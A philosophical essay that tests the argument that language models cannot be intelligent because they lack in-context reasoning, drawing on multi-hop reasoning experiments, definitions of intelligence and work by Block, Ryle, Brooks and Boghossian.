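# Whether language models lack in-context reasoning, and whether that bars them from intelligence

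## The argument and the systems it is about

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models, and since late 2024 developers have marketed some of them as "reasoning models". Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the name fits. Some sceptics hold that language models do not reason, that this comes from the kind of system a language model is, and that no successor built on the same principles will be intelligent. In numbered form the argument runs:

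1. Intelligence requires reasoning.
2. Language models lack in-context reasoning: they do not draw conclusions from the material put before them.
3. The lack is fundamental: it follows from what language models are, and more data, training, computation or tools cannot remove it.

So language models cannot be intelligent.

The conclusion needs all three premises. Without premise 1, a system that never reasons could still count as intelligent for its skill or breadth of knowledge. Without premise 2, there is no lack to explain. Without premise 3, the argument shows at most that the models of a given year are not intelligent. It does not show that language models cannot be intelligent, since later ones may be better.

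"Reasoning" must also mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. On a loose reading, to reason is to reach a sensible conclusion from what one has heard or read, and few people would deny that intelligence requires this. On a strict reading, to reason is to apply logical rules with a guarantee of validity. Language models plausibly lack this ability, but so do most humans, which makes premise 1 hard to accept. If premise 1 is read loosely and premise 2 strictly, they may both be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 83% counted reasoning among their criteria for intelligence, and 59% thought the systems of the time lacked it. The questionnaire described reasoning as "logical inference - deductive,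 abductive etc.", which fits either reading.

Another, smaller mismatch is that premise 1 is about reasoning in general, while premise 2 is only about reasoning in context. A system might be unable to reason about new material and still draw conclusions from things it learned long ago. For the premises to match, premise 1 has to mean that intelligence requires reasoning about what is new to the system. That is a natural reading, since many definitions of intelligence emphasize coping with novelty, but it is a stronger claim than premise 1 as written.

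### From prompt to answer

Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how language models process text in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. How the layers change the lists depends on the weights, which are the numerical strengths of the network's connections. Training sets the weights, and they don't change while the model answers.

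Within each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.

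The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text to produce the next one. The context is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. A model therefore has two sources of information when it answers, its weights and its context. A web search helps only because the results enter the context.

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights to better predict the next token in a body of text that can run to trillions of words. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Later training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers makes it usable. Reasoning models go through a further stage, mostly reinforcement learning, which trains them to write at length before they answer.

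That intermediate text is the chain of thought. Generating it is one way to use test-time compute, which is computation done while answering rather than during training. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way, which is to have the model attempt a question many times and take the most common answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form of in-context learning, in which a user writes a prompt with a few worked examples and a new question of the same kind, and the model picks up the task without further training, so its weights don't change.

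### One rule and two facts

A toy prompt brings the issue down to a manageable size:

> Every tovel wears the colour of its house. The tovel Pim lives in Orrin House. Orrin House is green. What colour does Pim wear?

A model cannot answer this by recall. It can name the capital of France because training stored the answer in its weights, but no training text mentions Pim, so the weights alone could at best produce a popular colour as a guess. The invented names rule out only recall of the conclusion. Puzzles of this form are common, and a sceptic can reply that the model fits new names into a familiar template, which is pattern matching in the sense of interpolation between similar examples.

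If the model must answer at once, with no written steps, it has to get from Pim to Orrin House and from Orrin House to green inside a forward pass. Researchers call each link a hop. The prompt is a poor test as it stands, because green is the only colour in it and a model could simply copy that word. Adding more tovels, houses and colours would fix this.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, ran essentially this improved version. They took chains of real facts from the database Wikidata, gave every entity an invented name, put the facts in the prompt among sixteen decoy chains with the same relations, and switched reasoning off. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones correctly. Accuracy then dropped, with Kimi scoring 58% at five hops and 29% at six, by which point the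 other two were at chance.

So a single pass is enough for Pim, at least in large recent models, but not for every task that looks equally short. The same team gave models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections. The models could name a neighbour of a given node 99 to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. The two-step task also requires ruling out nodes that are only one step away, and the connections have no labels such as "lives in", which may explain some of the difference. Detkov and colleagues call their results evidence of "a fundamental limitation of current models". That claim is weaker than premise 3, since it concerns current models with their written steps turned off.

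Smaller models can fail even at two hops. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models pretrained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. To answer the question, a model had to follow one link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year that was also in the prompt. Most models scored close to the one-in-three rate of guessing. With no distracting text around the facts, only the 8-billion-weight transformers (the standard design, built on attention) beat that rate by more than five percentage points. This is compatible with the Wikidata finding, because the three models that did well on those chains are far larger. Together, the two findings suggest that two-hop reasoning comes with scale and training, and that the transformer design alone does not provide it.

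The model can write out its steps, for example, "Pim lives in Orrin House. Orrin House is green. So Pim wears green." *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) calls the first two sentences *stated* steps, which repeat the prompt, and the last an *inferred* step, which adds something new. Once "Orrin House" is in the chain of thought, the next passes only need to look up the colour of a house, so a two-hop problem becomes two one-hop problems. More generally, *State over Tokens* (2025) explains that each pass starts afresh and the written tokens carry the state of the computation from one pass to the next. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve step-by-step problems that no single pass can.

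The text may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The model might have settled on green in its first pass and written the rest as padding, and a reader of the transcript could not tell. Kambhampati and colleagues argue this forcefully, though they regard the gain in performance as indisputable. Anyone who defends premise 2 by denying that language models reason in context therefore has to explain away correct answers given in a single pass as well as those given after written steps.

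### When the facts are not in the prompt

Suppose developers instead train a model further on separate documents, one with the rule about tovels, one that places Pim in Orrin House and one that gives the colour of the house. The prompt contains only the question. To answer at once, the model must combine separately learned facts that are stored only in its weights. This is called out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to work by Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they then prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

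Writers distinguish in-context from out-of-context reasoning in different ways, which can cause confusion. Evans, in the tutorial slides *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguishes them by where the premises are. Reasoning from "A implies B" and "A" is in context if both are in the prompt, and out of context if they appeared only in separate training documents. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues make the same distinction in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. But Evans (2026), in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, goes by where the intermediate steps are, so an immediate answer about Pim would count as out-of-context reasoning even if every premise were in the prompt. He adds that other definitions exist. The definition based on where the premises are suits this argument better, because premise 2 is about what a model can do with material in its prompt.

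The distinction matters because models are much worse at combining facts when the facts are in the weights. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on invented facts failed to combine two of them without written steps, though they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary pretraining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of this "compositionality gap", where a model answers two questions correctly on their own but fails the question that joins them. Some of those studies found that the network retrieves the connecting item, the equivalent of Orrin House, but its later layers often don't use it.

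Models have since improved. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

The Wikidata experiment allows the most direct comparison. The models that scored 100% on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt scored 37 to 64% from memory, even though they could state each fact correctly. Failures to reason from memory are a real weakness, and perhaps one that matters for intelligence, but they are not evidence for premise 2.

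### Who presses the argument, and who resists it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this complaint the longest. In a *New Yorker* article that he dates in Nautilus to 25 November 2012, he wrote that deep learning techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He wrote this about five years before the transformer was introduced, and "no obvious ways" does not mean that it is impossible.

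Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes the argument about language models specifically. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he called what they do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild plausible continuations from a vast and imperfect memory. As evidence, his group used the same device as the Pim example, disguising the names of the objects and actions in standard planning problems. GPT-4 had reached 30% accuracy on one of the original problems. Its performance collapsed on the disguised versions, while conventional planning software had no trouble. The result is good evidence about GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

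*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. Højer calls reasoning a key criterion of intelligence and describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each context a probability distribution over the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the training data, and training does not guarantee that this output is logically consistent.

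The description is accurate, but it is equally true of a model that answers "green" by applying the rule and one that answers by luck, because it specifies the input and output but not the steps between them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a closely related mistake, which is to infer that a system only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them. Højer's point about guarantees survives this objection, but it bears on premise 2 only if reasoning requires a guarantee. His own position is also weaker than premise 3, since he writes that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure.

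On the other side, *Language and Thought* (2025) defends the claim that language models engage in strong general reasoning. Its argument relies on the difference between fluency and coherence. A system could write a series of well-formed sentences and still show no reasoning, so reasoning is an achievement beyond command of language. Millière and Buckner take a middle position. They find the case for language models tenuous if reasoning requires beliefs and a personal endorsement of one's conclusions, but see growing evidence that such models can in principle meet the standard if it requires only the right sort of structured computation.

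Reasoning models may have kept alive a dispute that had centered on models like GPT-4. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose chains of thought anyone could read, in January 2025. Researchers now had to explain better scores and interpret pages of text full of "wait" and "aha". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes how researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in such models under surprisingly simple conditions, and how models of the same type then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2026 Marcus, in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, cited a new review of failures from Caltech and Stanford and called reasoning "still one of the core issues". Three months later a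 general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a well-known open problem in mathematics.

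## Whether intelligence requires reasoning

Much of the dispute takes premise 1 for granted. Højer starts from reasoning as a key criterion of intelligence, and *Language and Thought* defends language models by arguing that they do reason, so neither puts the premise in doubt. But "intelligence requires reasoning" can express at least four claims, which differ in how much they would prove:

- Reasoning is part of what intelligence is. A system that does not reason is not intelligent, however well it performs, just as a figure without three sides is not a triangle.
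- Reasoning is one component of intelligence among several. A system without it lacks something but may have plenty of the rest.
- Reasoning is a means to intelligent behaviour. A system without it will struggle with many tasks, but if it manages them some other way, it is intelligent all the same.
- Reasoning is evidence of intelligence. Observers who see no reasoning have one ground fewer for calling a system intelligent, and may have others.

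To conclude that language models cannot be intelligent, a sceptic must hold that reasoning is essential to the nature of intelligence. If reasoning is merely a component, a means or a sign of intelligence, a system that never reasons could still be intelligent to some degree. A sceptic could also make the argument valid by claiming that reasoning is the only means to intelligence. But if nothing can behave intelligently without reasoning, then intelligent behaviour shows that a system reasons, and the sceptic has to deny that models behave intelligently each time they improve. A sceptic who considers reasoning essential to the nature of intelligence can accept that models behave intelligently and still deny that they are intelligent.

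The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2025) distinguishes intelligence from signs of it in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport writes that, strictly speaking, the test measures language use, which is a sign of understanding language, and that this understanding is in turn a sign of intelligence.

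A machine can show signs of intelligence without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It scanned for keywords and returned stock replies, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. An intelligent machine might also show no signs of intelligence, because it could have reasons to hide it. So if reasoning is only a sign of intelligence, premise 1 is false as a claim about what intelligence requires.

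### Definitions with and without reasoning

A sceptic can easily find a definition of intelligence that mentions reasoning in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994). The first of its 25 items defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that covers, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complicated ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. Most of the other items concern IQ tests and differences between people and groups. Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, drafted the statement for the *Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over the book *The Bell Curve*, and republished it with a history in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997. She invited 131 experts to sign; 100 replied by the deadline, and 52 signed. Only four of those who declined gave the statement's conception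 of intelligence as their main objection.

The definition includes reasoning, but that does not mean a system without reasoning has no intelligence. The definition also includes learning from experience, yet few people would call someone unintelligent because severe amnesia kept her from forming lasting memories, and she may still be able to follow an argument and plan a chess move. If one item on the list can be missing, the wording gives no reason to treat another as required. Gottfredson wrote the definition to describe an ability that all healthy people have to some degree, so she did not need to say what would happen if one part were absent altogether. Later in the statement, she explains that a high IQ is an advantage because nearly all activities call for some reasoning and decision-making, which treats reasoning as something that intelligence helps people do.

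Her wording is also more typical of dictionaries than of researchers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions. Of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, nine mention reason or reasoning. Only two of the 35 from individual psychologists do, and none of the 18 from AI researchers does. The count slightly understates the support for premise 1, because a few psychologists use related phrases such as "think rationally" or "abstract thinking", but the AI researchers mostly define intelligence by what a system achieves.

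Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do so as well. Their own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out learning and understanding on the ground that these are implicit, since they help an agent succeed. The same would go for reasoning, which makes it a means. In related work they turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all environments μ

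The agent, π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations, actions and rewards. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is the sum of these weighted rewards.

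Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, and the other with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. An agent that earns 0.8 in both scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.225. If only the complex environment calls for reasoning, the agent that cannot reason scores just one ninth less than the agent that can.

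Nobody can calculate real scores this way, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. As a definition, though, the formula bears on premise 1, because an agent's score depends only on the rewards it collects, however it chooses its actions. If one agent works out each move and another reads it off an endless table, but they always act alike, they are equally intelligent by this definition. Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls the approach "implementation-agnostic".

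In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By this measure, the first is more intelligent.

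Chollet's definition, unlike Legg and Hutter's, distinguishes between systems that now behave identically, since one may have learned more efficiently than the other. But the definition does not mention reasoning, although Chollet called his accompanying set of puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Working out a rule from a handful of examples is an obvious way to learn efficiently, and perhaps the best way, but a system that learned just as efficiently by some other process would be equally intelligent under this definition.

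In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. One is "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve novel problems without relying only on learned schemas, which they test with deduction and induction. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and 0 out of 10 on reasoning, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% overall and 7 out of 10 on reasoning.

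Reasoning is one of the ten abilities scored, so a system with full marks on the other nine and none for reasoning would reach 90%. It would fall short of AGI, but so would a system that reasoned perfectly and could not process sound, since hearing is another of the ten. Deaf adults are intelligent, so scoring below 100% doesn't necessarily mean lacking intelligence. The definition supports an argument that language models without reasoning would not be AGI, but to establish premise 1, a sceptic would also have to explain why reasoning matters to intelligence in a way that hearing doesn't.

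The psychology behind the ten abilities cannot supply that explanation. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Such data show how abilities vary among people, but not which abilities another kind of system could do without. GPT-4 earned its 27 points without any for reasoning. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, and argues that researchers therefore need some way to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have.

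Some writers explicitly require reasoning for intelligence. In *A criterion for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a necessary condition for AGI is expert-level "hypothetic-deductive reasoning" across a sufficiently wide range of fields. Such reasoning means forming hypotheses and drawing out their consequences, and the paper's test asks a system to list the hypotheses that could answer a question. The early 2023 versions of ChatGPT fell short of experts once the questions became somewhat sophisticated. Most people would too, so a condition this strict may suit the kind of machine the paper describes, but it would exclude much of humanity if applied to intelligence in general. The condition also requires only that the machine "emulate" such reasoning, which would not satisfy a sceptic who cares about the underlying process.

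### What researchers count as intelligence

Højer and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers about their criteria for intelligence, and 83% included reasoning. The survey also asked about nine other criteria with working definitions, including generalization (86%), adaptability (83%) and planning (70%). Agreement about reasoning held across occupations, career stages and fields. Only 29% of respondents said the language models of the time were intelligent, while about 40% expected that future systems built on similar technology would be.

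These figures are broadly consistent with the argument, as is the finding that 59% thought models lacked reasoning. But the questionnaire asked which criteria were "relevant for your use of the term 'intelligence'", and a criterion can be relevant without being required. For example, height is relevant to being good at basketball, but some good players are short.

Some respondents probably counted reasoning as a criterion for intelligence and also called ants intelligent. When the researchers chose which animals and machines on a list they considered intelligent, more of them picked ants than chatbots built on language models. The overlap between this answer and their criteria is unpublished, so it has to be estimated. If about as many respondents picked chatbots from the list as called them intelligent when asked directly, more than 29% picked ants. Only 17% had left reasoning out of their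 criteria, so some of those who picked ants must have included it. Either they think that ants perform logical inference, which is how the questionnaire defined reasoning, or they did not mean that intelligence requires it.

This survey suggests that most researchers would find a theory of intelligence with no role for reasoning odd. That is useful evidence of how they use the word, but it cannot show that their usage refers to anything real. Block suggests, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that "intelligence" may work like the name of a natural kind, as "tiger" does. Something can look like a typical tiger and turn out to be another animal, and zoologists who had seen only its stripes could not settle the question by voting. If Block is right, the nature of intelligence is something to discover. Otherwise, usage may be all there is to go on, and the claim that intelligence requires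 reasoning only describes how people choose to use the word.

A survey also cannot show that models lack reasoning. This one closed in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, so the 59% mostly reflects experience with earlier systems. The respondents were mostly academics in Western countries who were interested enough to take part, and another 86 people started the survey without finishing it. Many of them left when the questions about intelligence began, which the team took to mean that researchers find the term hard to specify. One respondent rejected the notion of intelligence altogether and ticked some criteria "under duress" because the form did not allow an empty answer.

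### Intelligent action without deliberation

Animal behavior is a harder test than questionnaires of the premise that intelligence requires reasoning. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported in *Science* that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had repeatedly bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. This looks like both intelligence and reasoning, and if Betty worked out that a hook would catch the handle, she is not a counterexample. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying a routine that comes naturally to these birds.

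Suppose the crow was following a routine without reasoning. Many people would still call her intelligent, because she applied the routine to an unfamiliar material and got the food. They would be rejecting premise 1, that intelligence requires reasoning. A defender of the premise can reply that the crow did draw a simple conclusion, or that she was well adapted but not intelligent. The first reply broadens "reasoning" to cover almost any sensible adjustment, which makes it harder to maintain that language models lack it. The second keeps a strict definition of reasoning but requires a narrower idea of intelligence than most people have.

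In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) made a general case against the premise that intelligence requires reasoning. He declined to define intelligence, fearing a "deep philosophical regress", and settled for "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time". He thought AI researchers were wrong to start with thought and reason, which people know only through introspection. Most of what people do from day to day, he wrote, is routine activity in a fairly benign but constantly changing world, rather than problem-solving or planning.

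Brooks drew his evidence from robots. Shakey, built in the late 1960s by researchers at the institute SRI, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to work out a plan and then carried out the plan. Brooks calls this cycle sense, model, plan, act. Even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved, and with the largest computers available, Shakey and its successors were extremely slow, and most of the computation went into perceiving and modelling. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended these early systems to a changing world, though their designers had assumed they could do so after solving the static case.

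Brooks and his group at MIT instead built robots from many simple circuits that linked sensing directly to action, with no complete model of the world and no central planner. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a series of these robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks argued that an observer could sensibly describe such a robot as having beliefs and goals, even though nothing inside it manipulated symbols for them.

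The robots show that machines can do some tasks without the explicit reasoning that engineers had assumed was essential. How much this counts against premise 1 depends on whether getting around an office shows intelligence, and a sceptic could say it shows only competence. The point about daily life also proves less than it may seem to, because people who act on routine for most of the day can still reason when the routine fails. Premise 1 requires only that an intelligent system be able to reason, even if it rarely does.

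Someone who rejects premise 1 on Brooks's grounds acquires a new reason to deny that chatbots are intelligent. Brooks replaced reason with situatedness and embodiment, meaning that a robot deals directly with the world around it and has a body through which to do so. A chatbot that answers typed questions deals with descriptions and has no body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, weakens this reason by arguing that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are real environments in which software can act. On that view, a language model that runs commands on a computer would be situated, though not embodied.

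Gilbert Ryle had attacked a related view on purely logical grounds in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On this view, which he called the intellectualist legend, an act is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about how to do it and then acts on the result. But thinking about how to do something is itself something people do well or badly. If that thinking also has to be intelligent, the agent must first think about how to do that thinking, and so on without end, so no one could ever start. Since people do act intelligently, some intelligent acts must come without prior deliberation. Ryle gave reasoning itself as an example. People could spot fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of logic, so they cannot have been consulting those rules.

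One way to stop the regress is to say that the prior thinking must be correct but need not be intelligent. A calculator, for example, follows the rules of arithmetic without first deliberating about how to follow them. On this view, reasoning can still produce an intelligent act, but intelligence does not always come from earlier intelligent thought.

Either way, the regress refutes a stronger claim than premise 1, namely that every intelligent act follows deliberation. A defender of the premise can reject that claim and still hold that intelligent agents must be able to deliberate on some occasions. More narrowly, the regress shows that a language model's answer isn't unintelligent just because the model gave it at once, with no written steps. A person who sees immediately that Pim wears green has not deliberated in words either.

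### A machine that only looks things up

Ryle went further. He held that when people call a performance intelligent, they are judging capacities, skills and habits, not inquiring into causes. If Ryle is right, what happens inside a language model has no bearing on whether it is intelligent, and Premise 1 is mistaken when read as a claim about an internal process. Block set out to refute this view by defending what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Psychologism is the most serious philosophical support available to sceptics about language models.

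Block first gives his opponents the best definition he can find, which is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He defines it as a capacity so that a paralysed person, or a clever person who pretends to be stupid, still counts as intelligent. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, is not intelligent.

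The number of sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps in the style of Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, and records them on tape for a machine. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would answer "green" to the puzzle about Pim and Orrin House because a programmer had foreseen that exact puzzle and written down a reply.

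Block's machine responds sensibly to anything, yet he judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes any wit in its answers to its programmers. If he is right, the capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, and the process that produces the replies also matters. His judgment also conflicts with Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores the machine only on its replies.

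An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block himself starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take a hundred sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents offer an analysis of the concept of intelligence, which a counterexample can refute merely by being conceivable. This is a fair reply to a definition, but it helps less with the question of whether real systems that converse well are intelligent, because the impossible size of the table is a good reason to think that no real system works like that.

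Another objection is that Block has invented a new meaning for "intelligent". He replies with a story about a chess player, Jones, who faces two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. He looks like a genius until people learn how he does it. People already withdraw credit when they find out that a performance merely echoes someone else's intelligence, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already covers more than behaviour.

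Block's argument rules out lookup as intelligence, but his text is ambiguous about whether intelligence requires reasoning. Early on he says that by intelligence he means "something like the possession of thought or reason", which sounds like the full-strength form of premise 1. But his argument never uses that description. Instead, he says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. He guesses that this has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem-solving and learning, and admits that he wishes he could say more.

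Block also warns against taking the result to mean that intelligence requires one particular kind of processing. Suppose that people met Martians who traded with them, wrote for their journals and made enjoyable films, and then discovered that Martian minds worked completely differently from human ones. It would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were unintelligent. Psychologism, as Block defines it, requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, not that all intelligent behaviour come from the same kind.

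Many kinds of system fall between a lookup table and a reasoner. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, proposed adding this as a condition, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. That would exclude the lookup table without requiring reasoning. Block objects that the condition is ad hoc and may exclude people too, if human minds only postpone the explosion long enough to get by. He also notes that anyone who accepts the condition has conceded his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

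A further example in the paper suggests that the presence of reasoning would not settle the matter either. Block imagines a robot that contains a full description of someone's psychological mechanisms and uses it to deduce what that person would say. When asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot works out that the person would answer "Heraclitus" and makes the appropriate sound. The robot reasons constantly, but Block doubts that it thinks the thoughts it reproduces, because its deductions are about a person's psychology and never about philosophy. He admits that his case is incomplete. If the intuition is sound, a sceptic who finds inference inside a language model could still ask what the inference is about.

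Language models are not lookup tables in Block's sense. A model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers, far too few to store 10^1500 conversations, and no stored conversation contains the invented names in the Wikidata experiment. But a sceptic can draw a reply from Block's paper. Block suggests that engineers could shrink his machine by combining a smaller set of recorded conversations with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, and that many such tricks might save memory "without making the machine any smarter". On this view, a language model is a very compressed table with very good tricks. The size of the table cannot refute that description, but evidence that the model applies a general procedure to cases its tricks were not fitted to would count against it. Applying such a procedure is the sort of richness that Block had in mind.

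So Block gives a sceptic good grounds for a weaker premise, that intelligence requires some process more general than retrieving prepared answers. If every such process counts as reasoning, premise 1 follows. But premise 2 then means that language models have no such process, which is hard to reconcile with models that answered every two-hop question about entities that were new to them. If reasoning means only logical inference, with rules that apply whatever the subject, premise 2 is easier to defend. Premise 1 then needs a separate argument, which neither Block's machine nor any of the definitions above provides.

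## What counts as reasoning

A chatbot that prints "Pim lives in Orrin House. Orrin House is green. So Pim wears green" has produced a good argument. This does not show that it has reasoned, since a logic textbook also contains hundreds of arguments without making any inferences. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2018) distinguishes an argument, a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion, from an inference, a movement of thought.

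An inference also has to be more than one thought causing another. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he is not drawing a conclusion. Accounts of reasoning differ mainly in what else they require. The more an account requires, the easier it is to defend premise 2, that language models lack in-context reasoning, and the harder it is to defend premise 1, that intelligence requires reasoning.

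### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's answer is the taking condition, under which a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. The depressive does not regard his fun as evidence of suffering, so he does not meet the condition.

Boghossian's motive comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. He wants an account of inference that lets people assess a thinker's reasons as good or bad and hold her responsible for how she reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, he notes, but nobody is directly responsible for digesting badly, because people don't control digestion. So inferring must be something a thinker does and could have done differently.

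Quick, everyday inference is a hard case for the view that reasoning requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion. In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian describes someone who remembers on waking that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. It doesn't feel to him as if he is judging that the rain supports his conclusion. Boghossian replies that the taking can be tacit. Similarly, someone who has owned a phone for years unlocks it while thinking of other things, but the rules she once learned still guide her, and she will try to recall them if the phone does not respond.

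An older difficulty comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Carroll uses an example from geometry, but the Pim example works too. The Tortoise accepts the rule about tovels and both facts about Orrin House, but does not yet accept that Pim wears green. Achilles asks him to grant that if the rule and both facts are true, Pim must wear green. The Tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as a further premise, then asks why he should draw the conclusion from the longer list. He can ask the same question after each new premise, and months later he counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

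If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to apply it, and then another. Boghossian finds two regresses. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. He replies that in basic cases she has an intuition that the conclusion follows, so she doesn't need to infer that it does. The second concerns how taking the premises to support the conclusion leads her to draw it. He replies that general states can guide people directly. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left makes no inference when it does.

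The tennis reply may undermine the taking condition itself. If a conditional intention can guide a stroke without inference, perhaps premises can guide a thinker to a conclusion without the thinker taking them to support it. Crispin Wright (2012) concludes from the regress that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the condition cannot plausibly explain everything that people ordinarily know by inference.

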